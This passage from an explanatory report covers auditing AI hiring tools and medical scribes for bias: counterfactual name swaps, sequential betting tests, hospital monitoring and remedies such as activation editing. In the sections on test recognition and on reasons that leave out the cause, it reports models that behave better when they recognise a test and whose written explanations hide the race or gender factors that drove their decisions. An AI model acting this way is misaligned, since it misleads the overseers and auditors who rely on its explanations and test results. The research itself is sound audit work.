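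These measures could easily miss an omission. Two notes about chest tightness can be equally neutral and readable even if only one mentions the cold. It would be more informative to list the facts in the transcript and check both notes for each one. McNemar's test would suit the results, with an adjustment for clustering within each visit.

Researchers have more often swapped identities to test clinical decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Omar and colleagues that applied 31 social and demographic labels to 1,000 emergency cases and found systematic differences in urgency, imaging and mental-health referrals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a triage audit in which changing the patient's gender flipped 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. As with résumés, these rates don't show which gender was treated worse, or how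 many decisions would have flipped if the same case were rerun unchanged.

The result also depends on which label the test changes. In another triage audit cited there, which used patients' actual outcomes, models changed priorities in harmful ways for patients who were homeless or had a history of psychiatric illness or substance use. Race, language and insurance had no such effect, so a test that swapped only race would have missed the bias.

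*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares a case containing no personal details with the same case plus one phrase about the patient. This makes it easy to test many traits, but the phrase makes the text longer. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid that problem by giving every version a description with the same number of words.

### What a name stands for

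Names carry information about class, age and region as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what the names in its test suggested. All four identified the intended race every time. One also labelled 93% of the Black names lower-status, while another labelled none of them that way. No model labelled any White name lower-status. If a model penalises the Black names, the test can't show whether it is responding to race or to perceived class.

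Choosing higher-status Black names is only a partial solution. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites research by the sociologist Michael Gaddis showing that people perceive names common among children of highly educated mothers as less strongly racial. Stating the race outright, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids the ambiguity but is less realistic.

This matters more for fixing harm than for establishing it. A tool that rejects applicants because their names suggest poverty still disadvantages Black applicants if they have such names more often. A developer who removes only the model's response to race would leave that problem in place.

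### Proxies that a swap leaves in place

Pymetrics' models would pass any name-swap test because they have no access to names, yet 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Swapping names leaves every other proxy for race unchanged, and those proxies can cause the entire disparity.

The same is true of résumés. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from the real applications, and the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained, including their previous jobs and way of speaking. A tool that received only these redacted files would always pass a name test, because it would never see the names.

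In Barach's study, reversing every flipped decision raised the impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for non-White people. Both ratios were still far below 0.8 because education and working hours, which he counted as legitimate qualifications, also differ between the groups. His model predicts income, so the figures themselves don't apply to hiring tools.

An auditor can swap more signs of group membership, such as the alumni groups that Karvonen and Marks used. But if the auditor also changes the degree or work history, the two versions may no longer be equally qualified, and a difference in scores could be justified. Gaebler and colleagues accept this limit and say the paired test is typically a conservative measure of disparate impact. To find out whether a tool shows adverse impact, an employer still has to compare the selection rates of real applicants for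 each job.

### Artificial cases and tests that a model recognises

A swap can flip a decision only if the case is close to the cutoff, so the measured gap depends on how many borderline cases the auditor includes. If nearly all the test résumés are excellent, even a biased tool will recommend both versions. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each of their three fields, which limits how far their results apply to other applicants. Auditors of hiring tools can largely solve this problem by using the employer's own past applications, as Gaebler and colleagues did with the district's. The problem is harder to solve for scribes, because an actor reading a script rarely mumbles, interrupts or changes the subject as a patient might.

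A model could also behave better because it recognises the test. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models allocate charitable aid, therefore presents some comparisons openly and disguises others. Vohra and Ravikiran report that disparities in aid were several times larger when the comparisons were disguised. They found no such increase in hiring, lending or medical triage.

Their experiment also shows why ranking identical candidates side by side is a poor test. The models gave tied ranks every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether a model is hiding a racial preference. Submitting each version in a separate request makes the comparison harder for the model to recognise, because the two names never appear together. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names among stronger and weaker candidates in their disguised rankings, so that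 each group was equally qualified overall.

A disguised test might still be too weak to find anything, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so it could have missed a real bias of that size.

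## Monitoring decisions as they arrive

A paired test covers only the cases that an auditor thought to submit. Finding out how a tool treats actual applicants requires tracking its real decisions, usually by auditing a year's worth at once. Suppose a vendor updates a hiring tool at the start of October. The old version recommended 50% of applicants in both group A and group B, and the new one recommends 50% of A and 40% of B. An audit in January comes three months after the gap opened and may well miss it. If applications arrive evenly through the year, the new version handled only a quarter of them, so the gap for the whole year is 2.5 percentage points. Detecting that takes about 16 times as many applicants as detecting a 10-point gap.

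A sequential test can shorten this delay because the auditor can check it after every new decision without raising the overall false alarm rate.

### Why a weekly significance test raises false alarms

An employer could simply rerun the z-test every Friday. For a fair tool, one test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time, but each further look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. With the same number of new decisions between looks, the overall rates are:

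| Number of looks | False alarms when testing all data so far | False alarms when testing only the new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 52 | about 32% | 93% |

The values in the middle column rise more slowly because consecutive looks share most of their data, but they never stop rising. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

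Researchers who run clinical trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five planned looks, a z threshold of 2.41 instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, and with ten looks the threshold is about 2.56. But they have to fix the number of looks in advance, and an employer rarely knows how long it will use a tool.

### Betting against the tool

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, treat the audit as a betting game. No money changes hands. The auditor's imaginary wealth measures the evidence that the tool treats the groups differently:

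1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next decision from each group, she chooses a stake $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. A positive stake bets that the tool favours group A, and a negative one that it favours group B.
3. She looks at the two decisions, counting a recommendation as 1 and a rejection as 0, and subtracts B's result from A's.
4. She multiplies her wealth by 1 plus the stake times this difference.
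5. If her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level, she declares a disparity. Otherwise she returns to the second step.

With $K_t$ for the wealth after $t$ pairs and $Y^A_t$ and $Y^B_t$ for the two decisions, the update is

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t\left(Y^A_t - Y^B_t\right)\right], \qquad K_0 = 1$$

With a stake of 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% if the tool recommends only the applicant from A, shrinks by 20% if it recommends only the applicant from B, and stays the same if both get the same result. If the wealth starts at 1, two gains, a tie and a loss would take it to 1.2, 1.44, 1.44 and then 1.15.

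If the tool recommends both groups equally often, the difference averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake. The auditor's expected wealth therefore stays at 1 however long she keeps betting. If many auditors tested fair tools and each stopped on reaching 20, their average wealth would also be 1. But if more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, because nobody's wealth can fall below zero. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. This is Ville's inequality.

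A badly chosen stake makes the test slower but not less valid, provided the auditor chooses it before seeing the decisions.

### How long a ten-point gap takes

Take the tool that recommends 50% of group A and 40% of group B. In 30% of pairs (0.5 × 0.6) it recommends only the applicant from A, and in 20% (0.5 × 0.4) only the one from B. With a constant stake $\lambda$, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

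$$0.3\,\ln(1+\lambda) + 0.2\,\ln(1-\lambda)$$

per pair. This is largest at $\lambda$ = 0.2, where it equals 0.0101. The wealth has to grow from 1 to 20, and ln 20 is 3.00, so the test takes about 3.00 / 0.0101, or 300 pairs.

An auditor who doesn't know the gap can't choose the best stake from the start. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that begins with a stake of zero, moves it towards whatever would have won on past pairs, and never risks more than half the wealth. By a rough calculation, learning the stake in this way about doubles the time, to somewhere over 600 pairs. Their own upper limit on the average stopping time is proportional to

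$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap. For ten points the expression comes to 760, but it leaves out a constant factor, so it is more useful for showing how the time grows as the gap shrinks.

| Selection rates | Best stake | Pairs needed at the best stake | Fixed sample per group, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.40 | 73 | 91 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.20 | 300 | 385 |
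| 50% and 45% | 0.10 | 1,200 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 47.5% | 0.05 | 4,790 | 6,270 |

When the auditor has to learn the stake, the betting test usually needs more people than a fixed sample of the right size. But choosing the right size requires knowing the gap in advance. A company that plans for a five-point gap samples 1,560 people per group even if the true gap is 20 points, in which case the betting test would stop much sooner.

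The test can't make up for a shortage of applicants. For the example job, with 86 Black applicants and a gap of 11.7 points, it would need about 220 pairs even at the best stake. After 86 pairs the wealth would typically be about 3, which is weak evidence. When the data run out, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor draw one random number between 0 and 1 and declare a disparity if her wealth is at least 20 times that number. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, but an employer might find it awkward to explain that a verdict depended on a random draw.

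The betting method was tested on credit default, US census and health insurance data, but not on hiring data. Repeated significance tests without a correction occasionally found the gap sooner than betting did, but they raised false alarms in roughly half of cases or more. With a correction, they were nearly always slower.

### Pairs, applicant pools and tolerances

The two applicants in a betting pair are different people, unlike the two versions of one résumé in a paired test. The guarantee requires only that neither group has an advantage on average in the next pair if the tool is fair, regardless of the results of earlier pairs.

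Careless pairing can break this condition. Suppose most White applicants apply in the first week and most Black applicants in the fourth, and the employer raises the cutoff in between. If the auditor matches the first White applicant with the first Black one, and so on, she will compare people who faced different cutoffs. The test could then raise an alarm even though the tool treated everyone who applied at the same time alike. Pairing people who applied for the same job in the same week largely avoids the problem. If one group is much larger, the auditor can avoid discarding most of it by comparing each group's average result among applicants who have arrived since the last update.

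The applicants or the model may also change over time. Chugg and colleagues show that the test stays valid if the two groups' selection rates move up and down together, and that it eventually detects a gap that opens later and lasts. They simulated such a change by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test's false-alarm rate stayed within its stated limit, while the rate for even the corrected significance tests sometimes exceeded 10%. The betting test isn't guaranteed to detect a gap that opens for a few weeks and closes again. An alarm also can't show whether the vendor changed the model or a recruitment campaign changed who applied.

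Given enough time, the basic test flags even a gap of half a point. An auditor who wants to tolerate small gaps can subtract the tolerance from the difference in each pair and play two games at once, one for each direction, with half the starting wealth in each. The test then flags a gap when either game multiplies its starting wealth by 40. With a tolerance of five points, detecting the ten-point gap takes about 1,450 pairs at the best stake instead of 300.

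### Many jobs at once

A vendor that monitors hundreds of jobs has to correct for the number of tests here too. The standard remedy is to multiply the threshold by the number of jobs, which would raise it from 20 to 15,440 for the 772 positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested for adverse impact on Black applicants. Because wealth grows exponentially, the number of pairs needed rises much less than the threshold. Detecting a ten-point gap in one job would take about 960 pairs at the best stake, a little over three times as many as before.

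*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares this remedy with two ways of combining the evidence, multiplying the wealth across jobs and averaging it. Suppose an auditor monitors ten jobs, each with a wealth of 1.5. None is close to the corrected threshold of 200, but multiplying all ten gives 58, which is above the uncorrected threshold of 20. Now suppose one job has a wealth of 300 and the other nine have 0.5 each. Multiplying gives only 0.6, which hides the evidence of bias in the one job, whereas averaging gives 30, which is enough to raise the alarm.

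Multiplication therefore works best when many jobs have a gap, and averaging when only a few do. Bharti and colleagues also construct a test that balances the two. If few jobs have a gap, the test's average stopping time grows only with the logarithm of the number of jobs, as with the standard remedy. If many do, it falls as jobs are added. Their experiments on synthetic and real data support these results.

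Applying this to hiring would take care because the theory assumes that every job produces a new result at each step, while real jobs attract applicants at very different rates. Multiplication also requires the jobs' results to be independent, which may not hold because pymetrics sometimes uses one person's gameplay for several jobs. A combined alarm shows only that at least one job has a gap, so the auditor still has to find out which.

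### Limited access and gaps near the tolerance

An outside auditor may see only yes-or-no decisions, and may have to pay for each query. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) studied how much it helps to see more than the decisions. Their test compares how well two explanations fit the results so far: a gap within the tolerance and a larger gap. It stops with a pass or a fail when one fits sufficiently better, or with no verdict when the auditor runs out of cases.

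They audited models that predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, and compared men with women. The tolerance was five percentage points and the budget 4,000 queries. Some audits compared how often the models predicted a high income for each group. Others included only people who really had one, much as a hiring audit might include only qualified applicants. The researchers ran each audit 20 times, with these results for four cases in which the true gap exceeded the tolerance:

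| Audit | True gap in points | Average queries, decisions only | Average queries, raw outputs | No verdict, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 data, everyone | 9.2 | 2,349 | 708 | 25% |
| Older data, everyone | 17.2 | 191 | 77 | 0% |
| Older data, high earners, first model | 7.5 | 2,751 | 2,512 | 80% |
| Older data, high earners, second model | 8.2 | 2,492 | 2,717 | 70% |

The raw outputs are the numbers a model converts into a score between 0 and 1. Access to them cut the cost by more than half in the first two rows and made little difference in the last two. It also changed what the audit tested, because two groups can have the same average output and still pass a cutoff at different rates.

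In the last two rows, most audits ended without a verdict although the models clearly violated the tolerance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that a fixed-sample test gave the right verdict for both rows every time, but it could hardly have been wrong, because it used all 3,362 available cases, the same ones from which the researchers had calculated the true gap. Their sequential test also has no exact guarantee against false alarms. In two of 20 runs, it failed a model whose true gap was under one point.

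Betting tests also need a lot of data to detect violations that barely exceed the tolerance. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of group A and 39% of group B. The four-fifths rule tolerates a gap of ten percentage points, so this tool exceeds the tolerance by one point, with an impact ratio of 0.78. With that tolerance, a betting test would need about 36,000 pairs to establish the violation, even at the best stake. The positions with enough data for a test of adverse impact averaged only about 200 Black applicants. An employer using such a tool could truthfully report for years that its monitoring had found no violation.

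### Choosing the next case to check

An auditor with a store of past cases can focus on the kinds of cases where she has already found problems. Zhou and colleagues developed a betting test that remains valid even if she chooses each case based on earlier results and stops whenever she likes. It checks whether a system's accuracy falls below a set level in any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases.

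Researchers tested automated auditing on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes for 28 types of information. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across types. An automated auditor that was not given these figures learned to concentrate on the types with low accuracy and needed fewer checks than auditors with a fixed plan. In a separate experiment with planted errors, an auditor told where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases.

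The subgroups in the clinical experiment were types of information, and the test measures accuracy against a fixed level instead of comparing groups of patients. A hospital could adapt the test to search for patients whose notes are unusually poor, but a pass would mean little if the search was weak. In the experiment with planted errors, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems with a real fault.

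### What a hospital would record

US regulators track medical devices after they go on sale, partly by collecting reports of malfunctions and injuries. The researcher Maxim Topaz told Medical Economics (2025) that this oversight usually doesn't cover scribes because they count as administrative tools. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, propose auditing scribes in a similar way. They want auditors to collect medical speech from a representative range of patients and clinicians, measure more than the word error rate, and study what both groups need from a scribe. They emphasise that some speakers face disproportionate risks, including people with speech disorders or psychiatric illnesses.

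Waiting for doctors to report errors would not be enough. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco sent through a scribe's app. In 50,123 visits, doctors left 467 written comments, and 415 of the 470 doctors left none. A group of comments about sleep medicine seems to have come largely from one specialist. The comments revealed real problems, such as wrong drug names and doses, but using them to compare patient groups would mostly reflect which doctors write comments.

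A hospital would do better to draw a random sample of visits and check them itself, recording the following for each:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Consent to keep the audio for checking, and any refusal | Shows which patients the sample leaves out |
| Audio and a transcript typed by a person | Reveals words that the scribe misheard |
| The scribe's draft and the signed note | Separates the scribe's errors from those that survive review |
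| Each error and its clinical importance | Prevents trivial errors from outweighing dangerous ones |
| Patient's group, including language and any speech disorder | Allows the comparison |
| Clinician, clinic, microphone and software version | Helps find the cause of a gap |

The person who types the transcript will hear the patient's accent, but the reviewer who compares the transcript with the note doesn't need to know the patient's group. What the reviewer is told to do must stay the same throughout, because Fox and colleagues found that the number of errors depends heavily on the instructions.

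The hospital could score the clinical importance of errors on the scale that Taylor and colleagues developed for their pilot, which runs from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). An irrelevant detail scored 1 and a false statement that the patient had diabetes scored 4. Dividing the score of a note's worst error by 5 gives a number between 0 and 1, which the betting test can use in place of a yes-or-no decision. This would count five notes with trivial errors as equal to one with a dangerous error, so the hospital may prefer a steeper scale, which it would need to choose before looking at the data.

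Suppose a scribe makes a serious omission in 10% of one group's notes and 15% of another's. At the best stake, the test needs about 520 pairs. If the hospital checks 20 pairs a week and each recording lasts 15 minutes, someone has to listen to ten hours of audio a week for half a year. Learning the stake could extend this to about a year. If the second group's rate is 20%, the test needs only about 150 pairs, which takes under two months at the best stake. Monitoring would find large gaps well before a yearly audit, but not necessarily modest ones.

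The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) already recommends that hospitals continuously monitor word error rates by patient group. It suggests acting if the gap between key groups exceeds 10 percentage points, or if one group's transcription accuracy is below 90% of another's. These limits are generous and can miss large differences. If the word error rate is 5% for one group and 14% for another, the gap is 9 points and the second group's accuracy is 91% of the first's (0.86 / 0.95). Neither limit is crossed, although the second group's transcripts contain nearly three times as many errors. CHAI stresses that no clinical cutoff has been established, and also asks for a review when one group's error rate is materially higher.

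### The privacy cost

Checking an AI scribe's notes against the audio requires keeping recordings that hospitals and vendors normally delete. The Star's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026) reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and that Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days for its scribe. CHAI notes that some vendors delete audio immediately. A hospital therefore has to choose its sample of recordings within days of the visit.

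Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose a compromise in which the hospital would keep the audio for a short, fixed period with restricted access, use it for quality checks, and then delete it irreversibly. It could keep transcripts for longer, with names and other identifiers replaced. Patients could refuse without any effect on their care. Current practice can fall well short of this; in Australia, according to Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, consent to an AI scribe is often just a casual question or a sign on the wall.

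Letting patients refuse consent makes the sample less representative. Patients who want to discuss drug use or their mental health may be the most likely to refuse, so the hospital would learn least about how the scribe handles those conversations. Counting how many people in each group refuse shows the size of the problem but doesn't solve it.

Monitoring also burdens some patients more than others. If only 3% of patients speak a certain dialect, the hospital has to check a much larger share of their visits to compare them with everyone else. These patients, whom the monitoring is supposed to protect, would have more of their conversations stored and replayed, alongside a record of their race or disability. Doctors have reason to worry too, because the recordings could be used to judge them. Misrai and colleagues want an independent body to conduct the audits, and they want quality checks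 kept firmly separate from discipline.

### Who monitors now

No employer is publicly known to run a sequential test on its hiring tool's recommendations, and no hospital is publicly known to monitor how its scribe's errors differ between patient groups. Some may do so privately.

UCSF is probably the closest to monitoring decisions for bias as they arrive. Dai and colleagues hope to build a system that detects safety problems in real time, though their analysis doesn't compare patient groups. In workshop slides from April 2026, published with Lee's in *AI in Clinical Practice*, UCSF's head of AI monitoring describes a platform that tracks how people use AI, how it affects their work and skills, and what patients and staff think of it. The listed measures don't include differences in errors between patient groups. Another speaker reports in slides that 44% of US hospitals that use AI evaluate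 it for bias, but an evaluation can be a single check before launch.

At the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues linked doctors' ratings of 356 notes to patient characteristics to describe the sample, but did not compare error rates between groups. Doctors took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, far less time than listening to a recording would take. But most doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and they judged the drafts from memory. The hospital plans long-term monitoring that combines such ratings with the share of each draft that doctors change. That share takes almost no effort to collect, but a low share could mean either that the drafts were good or that doctors reviewed them carelessly.

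## Finding the cause inside a model and removing it

Monitoring can show that a tool recommends fewer women than men, but not what in the applications or the model caused the gap, so an employer may have to try a remedy without knowing the cause. Of the remedies researchers have tested, deleting names and editing a model's internal representation of race and gender had the largest measured effects, though neither removes every source of bias. Instructions not to discriminate didn't work reliably, and people who reviewed biased recommendations mostly followed them.

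### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Several weak clues to an applicant's sex can add up to a strong one. Suppose each of five details in a résumé, such as a sport or a volunteer post, is 1.5 times as common among women as among men, and the details are otherwise unrelated. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the odds that an applicant with all five is a woman are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Deleting one detail lowers this only to 84%. An auditor who tested the details one at a time might find only small effects or none.

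Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, showed this with nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with men or women of four ethnic groups, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to identify each applicant's gender. They scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every answer is right. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, about what guessing would give, and rose as they added activities (0.77), volunteering (0.86) and hobbies (0.98). Ethnicity was easier to identify because the languages alone revealed it.

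Information about a trait can be just as spread out inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, but the average difference between their activations grew through nearly all the layers. The researchers tried to trace this difference with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can more easily interpret, but found no feature that corresponded to race.

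The difference could still affect decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White names, multiplied the average difference by 40, and added it to the model's activations in a middle layer. Nearly all the approvals became denials. The opposite change rarely turned a denial of a Black applicant into an approval. This change is far larger than the one a name produces by itself, so the result shows that the model can use the information, but not that it normally does. An internal trace of race is therefore weak evidence that outcomes are biased. If they are biased, researchers still have to work out which trace to remove.

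### Reasons that leave out the cause

Asking a model to explain its decisions can fail to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. They examined 63 résumés for which changing the indicated race or gender reversed the decision. The model's written reasoning did not acknowledge either trait for any of them.

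Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. One language model suggested factors that might influence a decision, and another edited the résumés to strengthen or remove each factor. The researchers counted a factor as an unspoken bias if it shifted decisions significantly and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

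They used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and seven models. Five models had an unspoken bias in favour of women, and five had one in favour of Black-sounding names. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job didn't require Spanish. In a separate test on loans, changing one sentence about religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a serious obstacle in one version, but said in the other that the applicant's strengths outweighed the same ratio.

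Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline results. That claim is doubtful, since keeping only significant results tends to exaggerate the effects that remain. Across all three tasks, about a third of the 95% confidence intervals for the detected biases included zero.

Some models do mention race. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But it sometimes mentioned the factor only to call it irrelevant, and it still had racial biases in hiring that it didn't mention. A suspicious explanation therefore gives an employer reason to investigate, but the absence of one isn't evidence that the model is fair.

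### Deleting names and telling the model to ignore them

If names cause the gap between women's and men's scores, deleting the names should remove it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, which five models scored from 1 to 10. With names visible, women scored about 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. In the comparison with redacted résumés, women's advantage was 0.139 points, and deleting the names reduced it by 0.135 points.

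This result was almost guaranteed because the name was the only difference between the two versions. It confirms that the models responded to names, but it can't show how well deletion works on real résumés, which contain other clues. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name, so the researchers had to leave it out of that comparison.

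Tan and colleagues' experiment is a better test of what deletion leaves behind. They had 18 models compare each résumé with a version that lacked the added languages and pastimes. On average, the most favoured group's résumés won 6.5 percentage points more often than the least favoured group's. Details associated with Chinese men generally did best, and those associated with Indian applicants did worst. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gap is probably larger than ordinary résumés would produce. Some details, such as membership of a robotics club, could also be relevant to the job. However, when the researchers tested four models with résumés that differed only in the added language, the Chinese version still won most often.

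An employer could delete languages and hobbies too, but it would lose information that matters for some jobs. A more careful employer would delete only fields that the job doesn't need, then check whether a simple model can still predict the applicant's group from the rest. Gaebler and colleagues did this with teachers' applications and found that the model could still predict the group.

An instruction leaves all the clues in place and relies on the model to ignore them. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to ignore the candidate's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. The women's advantage fell by only 0.023 points, which was not significant. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

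Asking the model for an explanation before it decides doesn't reliably help either. This removed the racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, but in Tan and colleagues' comparisons the average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, with some models improving and others getting worse.

### Constraints during training

A vendor that trains its own model can make fairness part of the goal. In a typical version, training minimises

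$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\lvert s_A(\theta) - s_B(\theta)\rvert$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $L$ measures its prediction errors, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the selection rates of the two groups. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model accept more errors in return for a smaller gap.

Pymetrics used constraints of this general kind. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), the company aimed to avoid both disparate treatment, by not using certain attributes, and disparate effects. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they tested. Fair results in training therefore don't guarantee fair results in use, though the gaps might have been larger without the constraints.

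A constraint can fail because of a change in who applies, or because the training data contains so few members of a group that the model satisfies the constraint by luck. Developers also often constrain average scores, which are easier to adjust during training than selection rates, but equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates.

Biased labels can also make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites Sariola and colleagues, who analysed data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. They equalised how often each age group had a positive label, and the resulting models looked unbiased by the usual measures. When they corrected the biased labels in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained.

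### Equally accurate models and different cutoffs

Another option is to train many models and choose among the most accurate ones. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. One model rejects 20 qualified people from group B and makes no other mistakes. It recommends 50 people from A and 30 from B, an impact ratio of 0.6. A second model rejects 10 qualified people from each group, so it recommends 40 from each and has a ratio of 1. Both models judge 90% of applicants correctly.

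*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such choices are common. Finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than their first. This matters in US law because someone who challenges a selection practice can win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparate impact (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024).

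The developer has to check the chosen model on new applicants, because its gap may have looked small by chance. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 8 points, and the developer measures each gap with an independent standard error of 3 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 2.4 points on average. Whether models are equally accurate also depends on the labels. If a model counts as accurate when it picks applicants who resemble the current staff, the search may discard models that would have chosen better workers.

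The most direct remedy is to give each group its own cutoff. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, lowering group B's cutoff by the same amount makes the selection rates equal.

US employers generally can't do this. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed the ban after public employment offices had ranked applicants' test scores within each racial group. It is less clear whether the ban covers a constraint applied during training, since the finished model treats every applicant's data the same way.

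An employer may still change the cutoff for everyone. In the same example, recommending the top half of group A instead of the top tenth raises the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.92. But recruiters then have about five times as many files to read, which defeats much of the tool's purpose.

### Editing a model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop a chat model from using race and gender at all, after finding that instructions failed to prevent bias. They tested four instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, all four open models had racial gaps below 2 points. Adding details about Meta, with the same instructions, raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some combinations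 of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points.

The reason the instructions failed is less certain, since deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. Karvonen and Marks argue that nobody can write a prompt for every combination of employer, job and applicant, and that changing what the model does with the information is safer.

To find where the models represent race, they used an existing set of artificial decision scenarios and averaged the activations separately for each racial group. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, along which activations tend to be high for one group and low for the other. With $r_+$ and $r_-$ for the averages in a given layer and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each activation, the direction is

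$$u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma}$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ prevents activations that vary a lot anyway from dominating. The researchers then calculated the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along this direction, and moved the activations $v$ of every résumé to that midpoint:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right), \qquad v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

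Suppose the White average is 4 along the race direction and the Black average is 2, so the midpoint is 3. If a résumé's activations are at 3.7, the edit subtracts 0.7 along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text. They don't need to know an applicant's race to make the edit, because it sets all activations to the midpoint along that direction.

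The researchers had first tried setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint. This damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from the values those models normally produce.

The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group. This is the most impressive result, because the researchers had found the race direction using other clues in artificial scenarios, then applied it to real résumés.

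The edits had only small side effects on most models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates that the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither check tests whether an edited model still picks the best applicants.

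With a gap of 2.5 points, one group would still lose 250 interviews for every 10,000 applications. The study covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, so it did not test for bias by age or disability. Most of its scenarios lacked a detailed job description. The edit also requires access to a model's internal workings, which customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't have. Karvonen and Marks found the bias in those companies' models but could test the edit only on open ones. Customers also can't redo a commercial model's post-training, the stage at which Wang and colleagues found that models came to give group membership more weight.

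### Later evidence on internal edits

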